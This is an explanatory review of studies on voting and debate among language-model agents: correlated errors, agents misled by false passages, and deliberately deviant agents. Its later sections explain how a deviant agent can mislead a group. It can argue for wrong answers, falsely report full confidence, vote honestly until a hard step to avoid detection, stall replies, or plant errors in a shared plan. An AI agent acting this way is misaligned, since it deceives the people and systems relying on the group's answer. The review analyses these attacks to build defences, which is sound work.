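Using different models is the best-supported remedy. When Li and Hai ran one model three times, it usually gave the same verdict, with a median correlation of 1.00. Voting over the three runs therefore hardly reduced the loss. Verdicts from different models were less correlated. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also reports that mixed teams do better than uniform ones with the same computation.

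Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two responses. The frontier models among them were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of responses.

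| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective independent judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as among the Gemini models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The average between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding the five open models doubled the effective number of independent judges, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone were still more accurate. Part of the gain from 90.0% to 91.5% may come from having an odd number of judges, since Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong.

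On a second set of 300 pairs, the frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the open ones, and the mixed group scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Mixing models therefore seems most promising when they are about equally accurate.

A large, varied group can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A designer needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best, and the same questions can show which models make the same mistakes.

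### Different prompts

Giving each copy of a model a different prompt has done little to improve results in tests. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tried this with eight copies of gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level maths problems. Across the eight copies, the prompts used up to four strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. When every copy had the same prompt, the vote solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38.

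Nitarach ran each mixture only once, and single-prompt runs ranged from 34 to 42, so these results do not show whether mixing prompts helps or harms. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a much larger effect, reducing the average to 31.0. Nitarach argues that mixing prompts failed because the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, but the formula for estimating that correlation gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any split vote among *N* copies.

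Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between their five open models, using two styles of prompt. On their main dataset, two judges shared errors just as often with different prompt styles as with the same style.

### Separate evidence

Varying the models and prompts cannot supply a missing fact. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that agents search independently and use different sources. In Kota's study, this might have helped with the Glen Powell question, since a separate search could have found an article that named him. It would probably not have helped with the Medicaid question, where the models had the relevant figures but interpreted them the same way.

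*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that read one shared feed. The agents accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed it. The researchers propose recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion, so that later agents can tell independent support from repetition.

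These remain proposals, because none of the studies compared voters who shared their evidence with voters who gathered their own. Separate searches may return the same articles, and dividing the evidence among agents could make each one less accurate. In a task like the Towers of Hanoi, agents have no outside evidence to gather, since they all need the same rules and position.

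## One misinformed agent among three

When agents search for evidence separately, one of them may find something false and believe it. The others can outvote that agent, but if they all discuss the question first, it may persuade them. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* by giving a false passage to some of the agents in a debate. They call these systems benign because no agent tries to deceive the others.

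### Separating the debate from the vote

Suppose one of three agents has read a false passage, and the group debates, votes and gets the right answer. The debate may have corrected the misinformed agent, or the other two may have outvoted it.

On a set of ethics questions, a single copy of Llama 3.3 70B misinformed by a false passage was right 33% of the time, while a debate with one misinformed agent among three was right 81% of the time. When three copies answered independently, one of them with the false passage, their majority vote was right 88% of the time. Because voting without discussion also did much better than the single misinformed agent, comparing the debate with that agent doesn't show whether the improvement came from discussion or from voting.

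Becker and colleagues use this kind of vote as their baseline. It is ordinary self-consistency, except that the number of samples given the false passage equals the number of misinformed agents in the debate. The difference in accuracy between the debate and the vote estimates the effect of the discussion.

The baseline also shows that copies of a model share errors. Llama was right 89% of the time without the passage and 33% with it. If errors were independent, a vote would be right 85% of the time with one misinformed agent and 50% with two. The actual figures were 88% and 35%. Two copies with the same information tend to give the same answer, so accuracy falls sharply when misinformed agents are in the majority.

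### Questions and false passages

The experiments used three open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from WinoGrande (which of two options fits a blank in a sentence), ETHICS (whether most people would consider an action ethical) and Complex Web Questions (facts that take several steps to find).

Llama wrote a false fact for each question and then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. Llama's false fact points to Laos without naming it, by describing a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856 and adding that tourists often confuse the two countries' codes.

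A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. A relevant true passage usually raised it. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM lost 19 points on ETHICS when given a false passage written for another question. The style of the passage made little difference, so the debates used the plain false facts.

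The debates also used a passage only if two language models both confirmed that it contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. For WinoGrande, the models checked only that the passage supported a wrong answer, because WinoGrande's sentences describe fictional situations. This left 98 factual questions, 114 ethics questions and 183 WinoGrande questions.

Passages selected this way do more damage than a typical false passage would. On ETHICS, verified passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, and the rest lowered it by 14 to 27. The two models that checked the passages, GLM and gpt-oss-120b, also took part in the debates. However, the ranking of the three models from most to least easily misled stayed the same when each judge was tested on passages the other had verified.

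### Zero to three misinformed agents

Each debate had three copies of one model, and between zero and three of them had the false passage. The first agent proposed an answer. Each later agent read the current draft and either agreed or wrote a better one. The agents spoke in the same order in every round.

Under voting, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted anonymously on their final answers, with up to two more rounds to break a tie. Under what the researchers call consensus, the group's answer was the last speaker's answer in the final round. Unlike the consensus rules in earlier debate experiments, this rule did not require a majority to agree.

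The table gives accuracy on the ethics questions, averaged over the three models.

| Misinformed agents | Independent vote | Debate, voting | Debate, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 85.9% | 77.2% | 67.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 37.4% | 56.1% | 56.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.5% | 43.5% | 46.9% |

Debate made little difference when no agent was misinformed, as in most of the earlier comparisons. It hurt when one agent was misinformed and helped when two or three were. The next table shows how many points debate under voting gained or lost compared with the independent vote.

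| Questions | Model | 1 of 3 misinformed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions | Llama 3.3 70B | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| ETHICS | Llama 3.3 70B | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande | Llama 3.3 70B | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | −2 | +14 | +5 |
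| | gpt-oss-120b | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On ETHICS, debate was 7 to 12 points worse under voting and 15 to 20 points worse under consensus. After correction for the study's 72 comparisons, the consensus losses were still significant for all three models, but the voting loss was significant only for gpt-oss-120b.

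On Complex Web Questions, the result depends on how the researchers count split votes. Answers are open-ended, and on 23% to 58% of the questions no two of the three samples matched exactly. In those cases, the baseline uses the first sample's answer. Counting them as wrong instead would put debate with one misinformed agent 10 to 16 points ahead of the vote. Using the first sample seems fairer, because two correct answers can differ in wording.

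With a misinformed majority, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. The exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate lowered accuracy at every level of exposure. Even where debate helped, it did not recover all the accuracy lost to misinformation. When all three agents were misinformed, a debate was 16 to 45 points less accurate than one uninformed agent.

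It is less clear why debate helped. Becker and colleagues did not test whether agents would have improved as much if each had revised its answer without seeing the others'. The prompts also differed. In the independent vote, the passage appeared alongside the question, but in the debate it was part of the description of the agent's role, where the model may have given it less weight.

Extra votes do not seem to explain the gain. When every sample was misinformed, a vote over fifteen samples of gpt-oss-120b was right on 32% of the ethics questions and a vote over three was right on 30%, compared with 43% for a debate. However, the debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the three-sample vote used 900 to 4,800.

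### More disagreement, not more persuasion

The misinformed agent began with the intended wrong answer in 30% to 64% of the debates. In those debates, Becker and colleagues measured how often each uninformed agent disagreed with it and how often those that disagreed had switched to its answer by the next round. They made the same measurements for an uninformed agent in place of the misinformed one.

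With gpt-oss-120b on WinoGrande, the two uninformed agents each initially disagreed with the misinformed agent 71% of the time, and 28% of these disagreements ended in a switch. That is 2 × 0.71 × 0.28, or about 0.4 switches per debate. The two uninformed agents disagreed with each other 7% of the time. A given one of them persuaded the other in 71% of those cases, or 0.05 switches per debate.

The misinformed agent was less persuasive in each disagreement than an uninformed agent, but it disagreed about ten times as often and could influence two uninformed agents instead of one. The other models and question sets showed a similar pattern between the first and second rounds. Uninformed agents were more persuasive partly because they are usually right when they disagree. Between the second and third rounds, misinformed and uninformed agents were about equally persuasive.

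On ETHICS, discussion brought the uninformed and misinformed agents closer together. The share of uninformed agents with the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first round to between 26% and 31% in the third, depending on the model, while the share among misinformed agents fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. This makes the vote less accurate when the uninformed agents are the majority, because they would have won it without discussion, and more accurate when they are outnumbered.

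Uninformed agents rarely corrected a misinformed one completely. In WinoGrande debates with five agents, 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with the wrong answer ended with the right one. Accuracy under voting was 75% to 85% with no misinformed agents, 68% to 78% with one, and 37% to 51% with five. The study has no independent vote among five agents to compare with these figures.

One well-informed agent can also help a group. On the full set of WinoGrande questions, giving one of three agents a relevant true passage raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and giving it to all three raised accuracy by 5 to 8. A false passage lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points when one agent had it and by 17 to 23 when all three did. One informed agent produced about half or more of the gain from informing all three, while one misinformed agent caused about a quarter of the loss from misinforming all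 three. There is no matching vote result for the true passages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussion.

### Speaking order

The misinformed agent had more influence when it spoke last. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it in the first round switched to its answer 0% to 17% of the time if it had spoken first, 8% to 33% if second and 24% to 62% if last. When it speaks last, its answer is the draft that the next agent has to improve. Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the group's answer, which explains much of the gap between voting and consensus when one agent is misinformed.

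These rates probably exaggerate the effect of order. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the others read its answer before giving their own. Those who still disagree have already resisted it once and may be harder to persuade later.

A fixed speaking order can also distort an experiment. In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. Llama agents that disagreed with it on factual questions switched to its answer 66% of the time, compared with 6% for an uninformed agent's answer. When the researchers varied its position and used only verified passages, the rates were 32% for the misinformed agent's answer and 39% for an uninformed agent's. Further checks showed that the choice of passages did not cause the change, so the misinformed agent had seemed persuasive mainly because it spoke last.

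*When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker in debates where agents take turns. It also cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged finished responses in an agent's prompt and found that later ones had more influence. That experiment does not capture how an agent that speaks first can affect everything the others write.

The effect of speaking order may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. Early in the debate, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

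### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues added a sentence to every agent's instructions to warn that any extra information might be wrong and should be checked against the task and the agent's own knowledge. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. The largest gains were for gpt-oss-120b on WinoGrande, where accuracy under voting rose from 48% to 65%, still well below the 85% it reached without misinformation.

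The warning helped less with one misinformed agent, because the other two often outvoted that agent even without the warning. It added 6 to 10 points for Llama and gpt-oss-120b on WinoGrande and for gpt-oss-120b on ETHICS.

A warning could also make agents distrust true information. Under voting, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points when the passage was true or absent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a loss of several points. Under consensus, the warning lowered GLM's accuracy on WinoGrande by 7 points when there was no passage. The researchers tested the warning only in debates, so it is unclear whether it would help as much in an independent vote, which takes less computation.

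They also tried a verifier, a separate agent that read the discussion before the vote and listed every claim that the question did not support. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but brought no measurable gain, and it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. Becker and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the agents had already stated their answers by then. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed, because it had to list correct background knowledge that went beyond the question along with false claims, although it could mark each claim as plausible or doubtful.

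### A false premise at one step

All these experiments measured votes on answers, with or without discussion. None had agents vote on steps, so any conclusions about step-level voting are partly conjecture.

If only one agent believes a false premise, a vote on the step that uses it may correct the resulting error. Suppose agent C in the library example has read that each shelf holds 15 books and writes 180 at the first step. The other two agents vote for 240. C then continues from 240, so its false belief no longer matters. Under final-answer voting, C would carry the error to the end, and the right answer would win only if both other agents avoided every mistake.

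We can estimate the difference with the ten-step problem, in which each agent gets a step right 90% of the time. Suppose one of three agents always errs at one step because of something it has read, but is as accurate as the others on the remaining nine. If all errors lead to the same wrong option, the group gets the affected step right only when both other agents do, which happens with probability 0.81. Under step voting, the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 0.75 to 0.63. Under final-answer voting, both other agents must solve the whole problem, so the chance of success falls from 0.28 to 0.12.

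The calculation assumes that the agents vote before they discuss. The debate results suggest that voting first is safer when at most one agent is likely to be misinformed.

A false premise can also win the vote. If two of the three agents read the wrong number of books per shelf, 180 wins and the third agent has to continue from it. Final-answer voting would also return the wrong answer, but it would leave one correct chain that a verifier or a later debate could find, while step-level voting leaves none.

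One misinformed agent may be enough if the others have no view of their own, for example because only that agent looked up the fact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents typically accept flawed input from other agents without questioning it. The agents in the debates were more resistant, since most of those that disagreed with the misinformed agent did not adopt its answer in the next round. But they had their own answers to defend and saw the false claim as another participant's opinion, whereas in step-level voting later agents receive the winning step as settled.

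*From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an agent as adopting an error only when the agent relies on the false claim as a premise, not when it just repeats the claim. By that definition, every agent adopts a wrong step once that step wins a step-level vote. A warning about "extra information" might not help after the vote, because the false claim now looks like part of the agreed solution.

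## One deliberately deviant agent

A deviant agent votes for wrong options on purpose, whereas a misinformed agent does so only where its false belief matters, and the other agents may change its mind. If agents vote without seeing each other's answers, a deviant can do harm only when its vote is *pivotal*, meaning that a different vote would have changed the result. With five agents and two options, this happens when the other four split two to two.

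Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, work out the case of three agents that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If a deviant replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. The 25.6-point loss comes entirely from cases where the other two agents split, making the third vote pivotal. They split 32% of the time, and an honest third agent would have been right in four-fifths of those cases.

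The loss also depends on which agent the deviant replaces. A majority vote among three agents with accuracies of 75%, 80% and 85% is right 89.75% of the time. Replacing the best agent with a deviant lowers this to 60%, while replacing the weakest lowers it to 68%.

Copies of one model tend to be right on the same questions, so they split less often and a silent deviant has less influence on the vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two honest GPT-3.5 agents were each right about 55% of the time before any discussion. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right on 31% of the questions. The vote among these two and a deviant was right on 47%, although some of the difference may come from how the program broke three-way ties.

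### Changing the other votes

In a debate, a deviant can also persuade the other agents, so it can win even when its vote alone would not have changed the result. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this with groups of three copies of one model. They instructed one copy in each group to argue for a wrong answer. The agents answered once, then revised their answers twice after reading the others' responses. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

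| Model | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate | Honest agent, first answer | Honest agent, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 23% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 18% | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41% | 27% | 49% | 35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 44% | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 67% | 74% | 73% |

The deviant took part in both votes, so the drop in accuracy from the first to the second shows how much harm the discussion added. Discussion halved the vote's accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on average. On MMLU, GPT-4o's vote fell from 81% to 75%, though the honest agents there barely changed. Most of that drop probably came from the deviant, which gave the right answer, against its instructions, 33% of the time at first but only 16% of the time by the end.

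GPT-4o may be hard to persuade, or it may be bad at arguing for a falsehood. The table cannot show which is true, because every deviant agent was a copy of the model it was trying to mislead.

Longer debates did not help. In tests of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. A warning that some agents might be trying to mislead the rest helped only some models.

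These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) repeated the test with gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, again with one deviant among three agents. Accuracy fell by 8.57 points in an ordinary debate. It fell by 2.86 points, from 92.86% to 90.00%, under the paper's method, which learns which agents should communicate. These percentages match a test of 70 questions, in which case the deviant reduced the number of correct answers by six in the debate and by two under the paper's method.

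### Groups that never agree

A deviant can also stop a group from reaching any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each honest agent received a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if the honest agents then all held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

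Even without deviants, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four agents succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% vs. 33.3%). In runs without malicious agents, warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four deviant agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time. They rarely stopped on an invalid result.

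The stopping rule explains part of this. If the deviants never vote to stop, six of the eight honest agents must do so when there is one deviant, seven when there are two, and all eight when there are three or four. The deviants were also told to prevent agreement, and the task had no correct number for them to lead the group away from. The experiment therefore shows that deviants can block a decision, but gives little evidence of how easily they could steer one. A plurality vote among a fixed number of agents avoids such blocking, because it ends as soon as the votes are cast.

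### Six malicious agents in seven

Computer scientists call a component *Byzantine* if it may fail in any way, including by lying. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who have to agree on a plan although some may be traitors. If the members of a group must reach agreement by sending messages, and a traitor can tell different members different things, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* Byzantine ones.

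*The Six Sigma Agent* plans for only 2*f* + 1 agents, on the grounds that language models make mistakes but don't lie. If a trusted program collects one vote from each agent, 2*f* + 1 is enough even against liars, provided that every honest agent is right. That condition is hard to meet, because with two deviants among five agents, one error by an honest agent loses the vote. If honest agents err 1% of the time, the vote fails on 3% of steps, and at least one vote fails in 26% of ten-step problems.

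Surprisingly, given this background, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents still reached correct answers when six were malicious. In their method, CP-WBFT, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence.

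The "malicious" agents were weaker models. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was the honest agent and six copies of GPT-3.5 were the malicious ones. The paper's printed prompts for the first experiments contain a request for a helpful, step-by-step solution and no instruction to mislead. In those experiments, the seven agents' average accuracy on GSM8K problems was 63% to 71% before they communicated. If six of them had always been wrong, the average could not have exceeded 14%.

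In another version, the confidence score came from a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. There the six weaker agents do seem to have been wrong every time, and the method reached 100% accuracy. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per benchmark, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The result shows that confidence scores can identify the better model when no agent misreports them.

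Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, repeated the test with deviants that gave wrong answers and falsely reported full confidence. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers for itself, discards up to three that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents ended on the right answer when every agent could read every other agent's answer.

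| Honest agents | Benchmark | Deviants | CP-WBFT | Agents judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 | MATH (100 problems) | 1 of 7 | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Common sense (30 questions) | 1 of 7 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with and without long reasoning | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1 of 7 | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | HMMT-25 (competition maths) | 3 of 7 | 10.0% | 93.3% |

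A single lying agent among seven was enough to ruin the method, although an earlier study had suggested that it could withstand six faulty agents. The results differ because the agents in the first study made honest mistakes and reported their confidence honestly, while the second study tested an agent that lied.

The last row also supports a much simpler defence, which is to take a majority vote on the agents' first answers, without discussion. Four of the seven agents were GPT-5.6-sol, and all four solved every problem before they communicated, so this vote would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion lowered accuracy to 93.3% with the better method, which needs 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. Discussion can still be worthwhile when the honest agents are less accurate, because it lets the weaker ones improve.

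The better method mathematically guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An agent that misjudges answers can still discard the right ones.

### Medians and reputations

In Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some agents write answers, and separate evaluator agents give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria. To make the combined score hard to distort, the system combines the evaluators' scores using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move this median much less than they can move an average.

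Jo and Park tested this on one question with eight honest evaluators. The deviant evaluators gave full marks to a deviant's answer and zero to the others. The system still chose an honest agent's answer with six deviant evaluators, but with seven it chose the deviant's, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. Jo and Park attribute the failure to the method's tolerance limit. However, the honest evaluators scored the answers far enough apart that the ordinary median of the total scores would still have favored an honest answer, with 66 for the best honest answers and 39 for the deviant's.

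A system can also learn which agents to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a weight and update it after every question:

new weight = old weight × (1 + *η* · *c* · *r*).

Here *r* is a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of the group's answer, *c* is the agent's contribution to that answer, and *η* sets how fast the weights change. GPT-4o mini acts as a judge and assigns *r*. When the agents communicate, it also assigns each agent's *c*.

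The teams had two honest agents and three deviants, all small models such as Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the learned weights did better than the other ways of combining answers. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did best, even though most voters were deviants. Deviants occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, so experiments that use a language model instructed to mislead may understate the danger from a determined attacker.

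The method also depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut the accuracy of the Qwen agents on GSM8K by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a stronger judge is available, giving it the task directly might be better.

### A deviant on every step

All these experiments had agents answer whole questions or agree on a number. No published experiment appears to have put a deliberately deviant agent on a panel that votes on each step, so the following results are calculated.

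Suppose five agents vote at each step and the majority wins. Each honest agent errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same option. Without a deviant, a step fails only if at least three agents err. With one deviant, two errors among the four honest agents are enough. The table gives the probability of failure.

| | No deviant | One deviant |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001% | 0.06% |
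| 10 steps, vote on each step | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10 steps, vote on the final answer | 0.75% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 steps, vote on each step | 1% | 45% |
| 1,000 steps, vote on the final answer | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On the ten-step problem, the deviant agent multiplies the failure rate by about 60 under step-level voting and by about six under final-answer voting. Even with the deviant agent, failure is one-eighth as likely under step-level voting as under final-answer voting.

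Both facts have the same cause. If an honest vote is wrong with a small probability *ε*, the panel fails with probability of about 10*ε*³ without a deviant and 6*ε*² with one, so the deviant multiplies the failure rate by roughly 0.6/*ε*. For a single step, *ε* is 0.01 and the failure rate rises 60-fold. For a whole ten-step chain, *ε* is 0.096 and it rises about sixfold. The deviant therefore causes a larger proportional increase when the honest voters are more reliable. On a 1,000-step task, a panel that votes on each step almost always succeeds without a deviant but fails nearly half the time with one. Final-answer voting would almost always fail at that length, with or without the deviant.

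The factor of 60 also depends on the honest agents' errors being independent. Suppose that 1% of the time a single cause makes all the honest agents right or all of them wrong, as in the common-shock model. The deviant then raises the failure rate per step from about 0.011% to 0.069%, only a sixfold increase. It adds about as many failures as before, but the panel is already less reliable without it.

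If honest agents make different mistakes, a deviant does more harm when it can see their votes. Suppose two of four honest agents are right and the other two choose different wrong options. A deviant that has seen the votes can join one of the wrong options and force a tie. A deviant that votes blind, and so adds a third wrong option, leaves the right one ahead by two votes to one. If ties are broken at random, a step fails about 0.03% of the time when the deviant sees the votes and about 0.0003% of the time when it votes blind. Hiding the votes until every agent has cast one is an easy precaution.

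### The cost in votes

Under the margin rule of the million-step puzzle, the first option to lead by *k* votes wins, and a step fails with probability of about ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ if each vote is right with probability *p*. Suppose now that a deviant votes first and only once. The wrong option starts one vote ahead, so it needs a further lead of only *k* − 1 from honest mistakes. The step fails with probability of about

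((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ⁻¹,

which is what a margin smaller by one would give without a deviant.

One deviant vote per step therefore effectively reduces the margin by about one. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, it would cut the chance of a perfect run on the twenty-disk puzzle from 99.9% to about 35%. Raising the margin to 4 restores the 99.9%. A typical step then takes six votes instead of three, because the right answer needs five votes to lead the deviant's one by four.

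The margin must be much larger if deviants make up a fixed share of all the samples, because asking for more votes also brings in more deviant ones. If a fifth of the samples are deviant, a vote is right with probability 0.8 × 0.999, or 0.7992. For a 95% chance of success, the formula that Meyerson and colleagues used to choose their margin then gives 13 instead of 3. The table extends the calculation to other shares.

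| Share of deviant samples | Margin needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 13 | 22 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 211 |

If a fifth of the samples were deviant, the puzzle would take about 23 million calls instead of 3 million. Once deviants make up half of the samples, no margin is large enough.

Many of these extra votes are needed because voters are drawn at random, so a deviant may by chance be drawn many times in a row. A system with five agents, one of them deviant, could instead let each agent vote once before any agent votes again. At least four honest votes then separate any two deviant ones, and a margin of 4 gives a success rate above 99%. A typical step takes at most eight votes, compared with 22 under random drawing. The system must know which agent cast each vote and prevent one agent from posing as several.

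### Waiting for the weakest step

A deviant agent that votes wrongly at every step changes few results and is easy to notice, since it disagrees with the majority nearly every time. It could do more harm by voting honestly until it reaches a step that the other agents find hard, then voting wrongly.

Suppose honest agents err 20% of the time at one such step. A panel of five then gets the step wrong 5.8% of the time if all five are honest and 18.1% of the time if one is deviant. The deviant's vote at this one step adds 12.3 points to the failure rate, compared with only 0.6 points for voting wrongly at all ten easy steps of the earlier problem.

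The margin rule is less affected by a deviant agent because it collects more votes when agents disagree. At the same hard step with a margin of 3, one deviant vote raises the failure rate from 1.5% to 6.2%, and increasing the margin to 4 brings it back to 1.6%. At step 10,241 of the puzzle, which took 18 votes, voting would have continued if the runner-up had received one more vote.

Weighting votes by past performance gives little protection against this kind of deviant. An agent that has voted correctly on 999 steps would be trusted as much as any honest agent, so its one false vote would count fully. With final-answer voting, a deviant has only one vote on each problem and gains nothing by choosing where in its chain to go wrong, though it can still save its wrong answers for difficult problems.

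To use this strategy, the deviant has to recognise a hard step. It can do that easily if it sees the running count. It may also be able to if it finds the step hard itself, because copies of the same model are likely to struggle in the same places.

### Delay

A deviant agent can also be used just to slow the group down. Under the margin rule with *k* = 3, one wrong vote per step raises a typical step from three votes to five, which adds about two million calls on the million-step puzzle.

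A deviant agent that never replies can be worse if the system waits for every agent before counting, because every step then takes the full time limit. With a limit of one minute, the puzzle would take about two years, compared with 61 days at five seconds per move. A simple fix is to count votes as they arrive and move on when an option has the required lead. The silent agent then causes no delay as long as enough others reply.

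The risk is greater when one agent has a role that the others depend on. Jo and Park simulated systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the rest approve or reject it. Each deviant leader forced the group to start again with a new one, so in the worst case the waiting time grew almost in proportion to the number of deviants. In their own leaderless design, the waiting time stayed at about 221 seconds.

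### Writing the plan

Step-level voting protects against errors in carrying out a plan, so a deviant agent that writes the plan can corrupt the result without winning any later vote. If the strategy in the prompts for the million-step puzzle had contained a deliberate error, honest agents would have followed it. A unanimous vote would only have shown that they had followed it correctly, so adding votes or requiring a larger margin would not have helped.

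Final-answer voting is safer in this respect if every agent makes its own plan, because a deviant's plan then spoils only the deviant's own answer. It loses this advantage when all the agents work from one shared plan.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) measured the harm one malicious agent can do in systems where agents divide up a task and pass the parts to one another. The agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail, and could increase token use by up to 7.7 times and running time by up to 3.2 times. The proposed defence keeps a cryptographically verified record of every action, which an auditor examines. In tests with gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and traced them to the right agent.

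The agents could also vote on the plan, as agents did in the multiplication experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, so that a deviant's proposal would have to win a vote before it could do harm. But plans are harder to compare than moves, because a bad split of the task may look reasonable until someone tries to carry it out. A deviant can also argue for a bad split, as the deviants in the debates argued for wrong answers.
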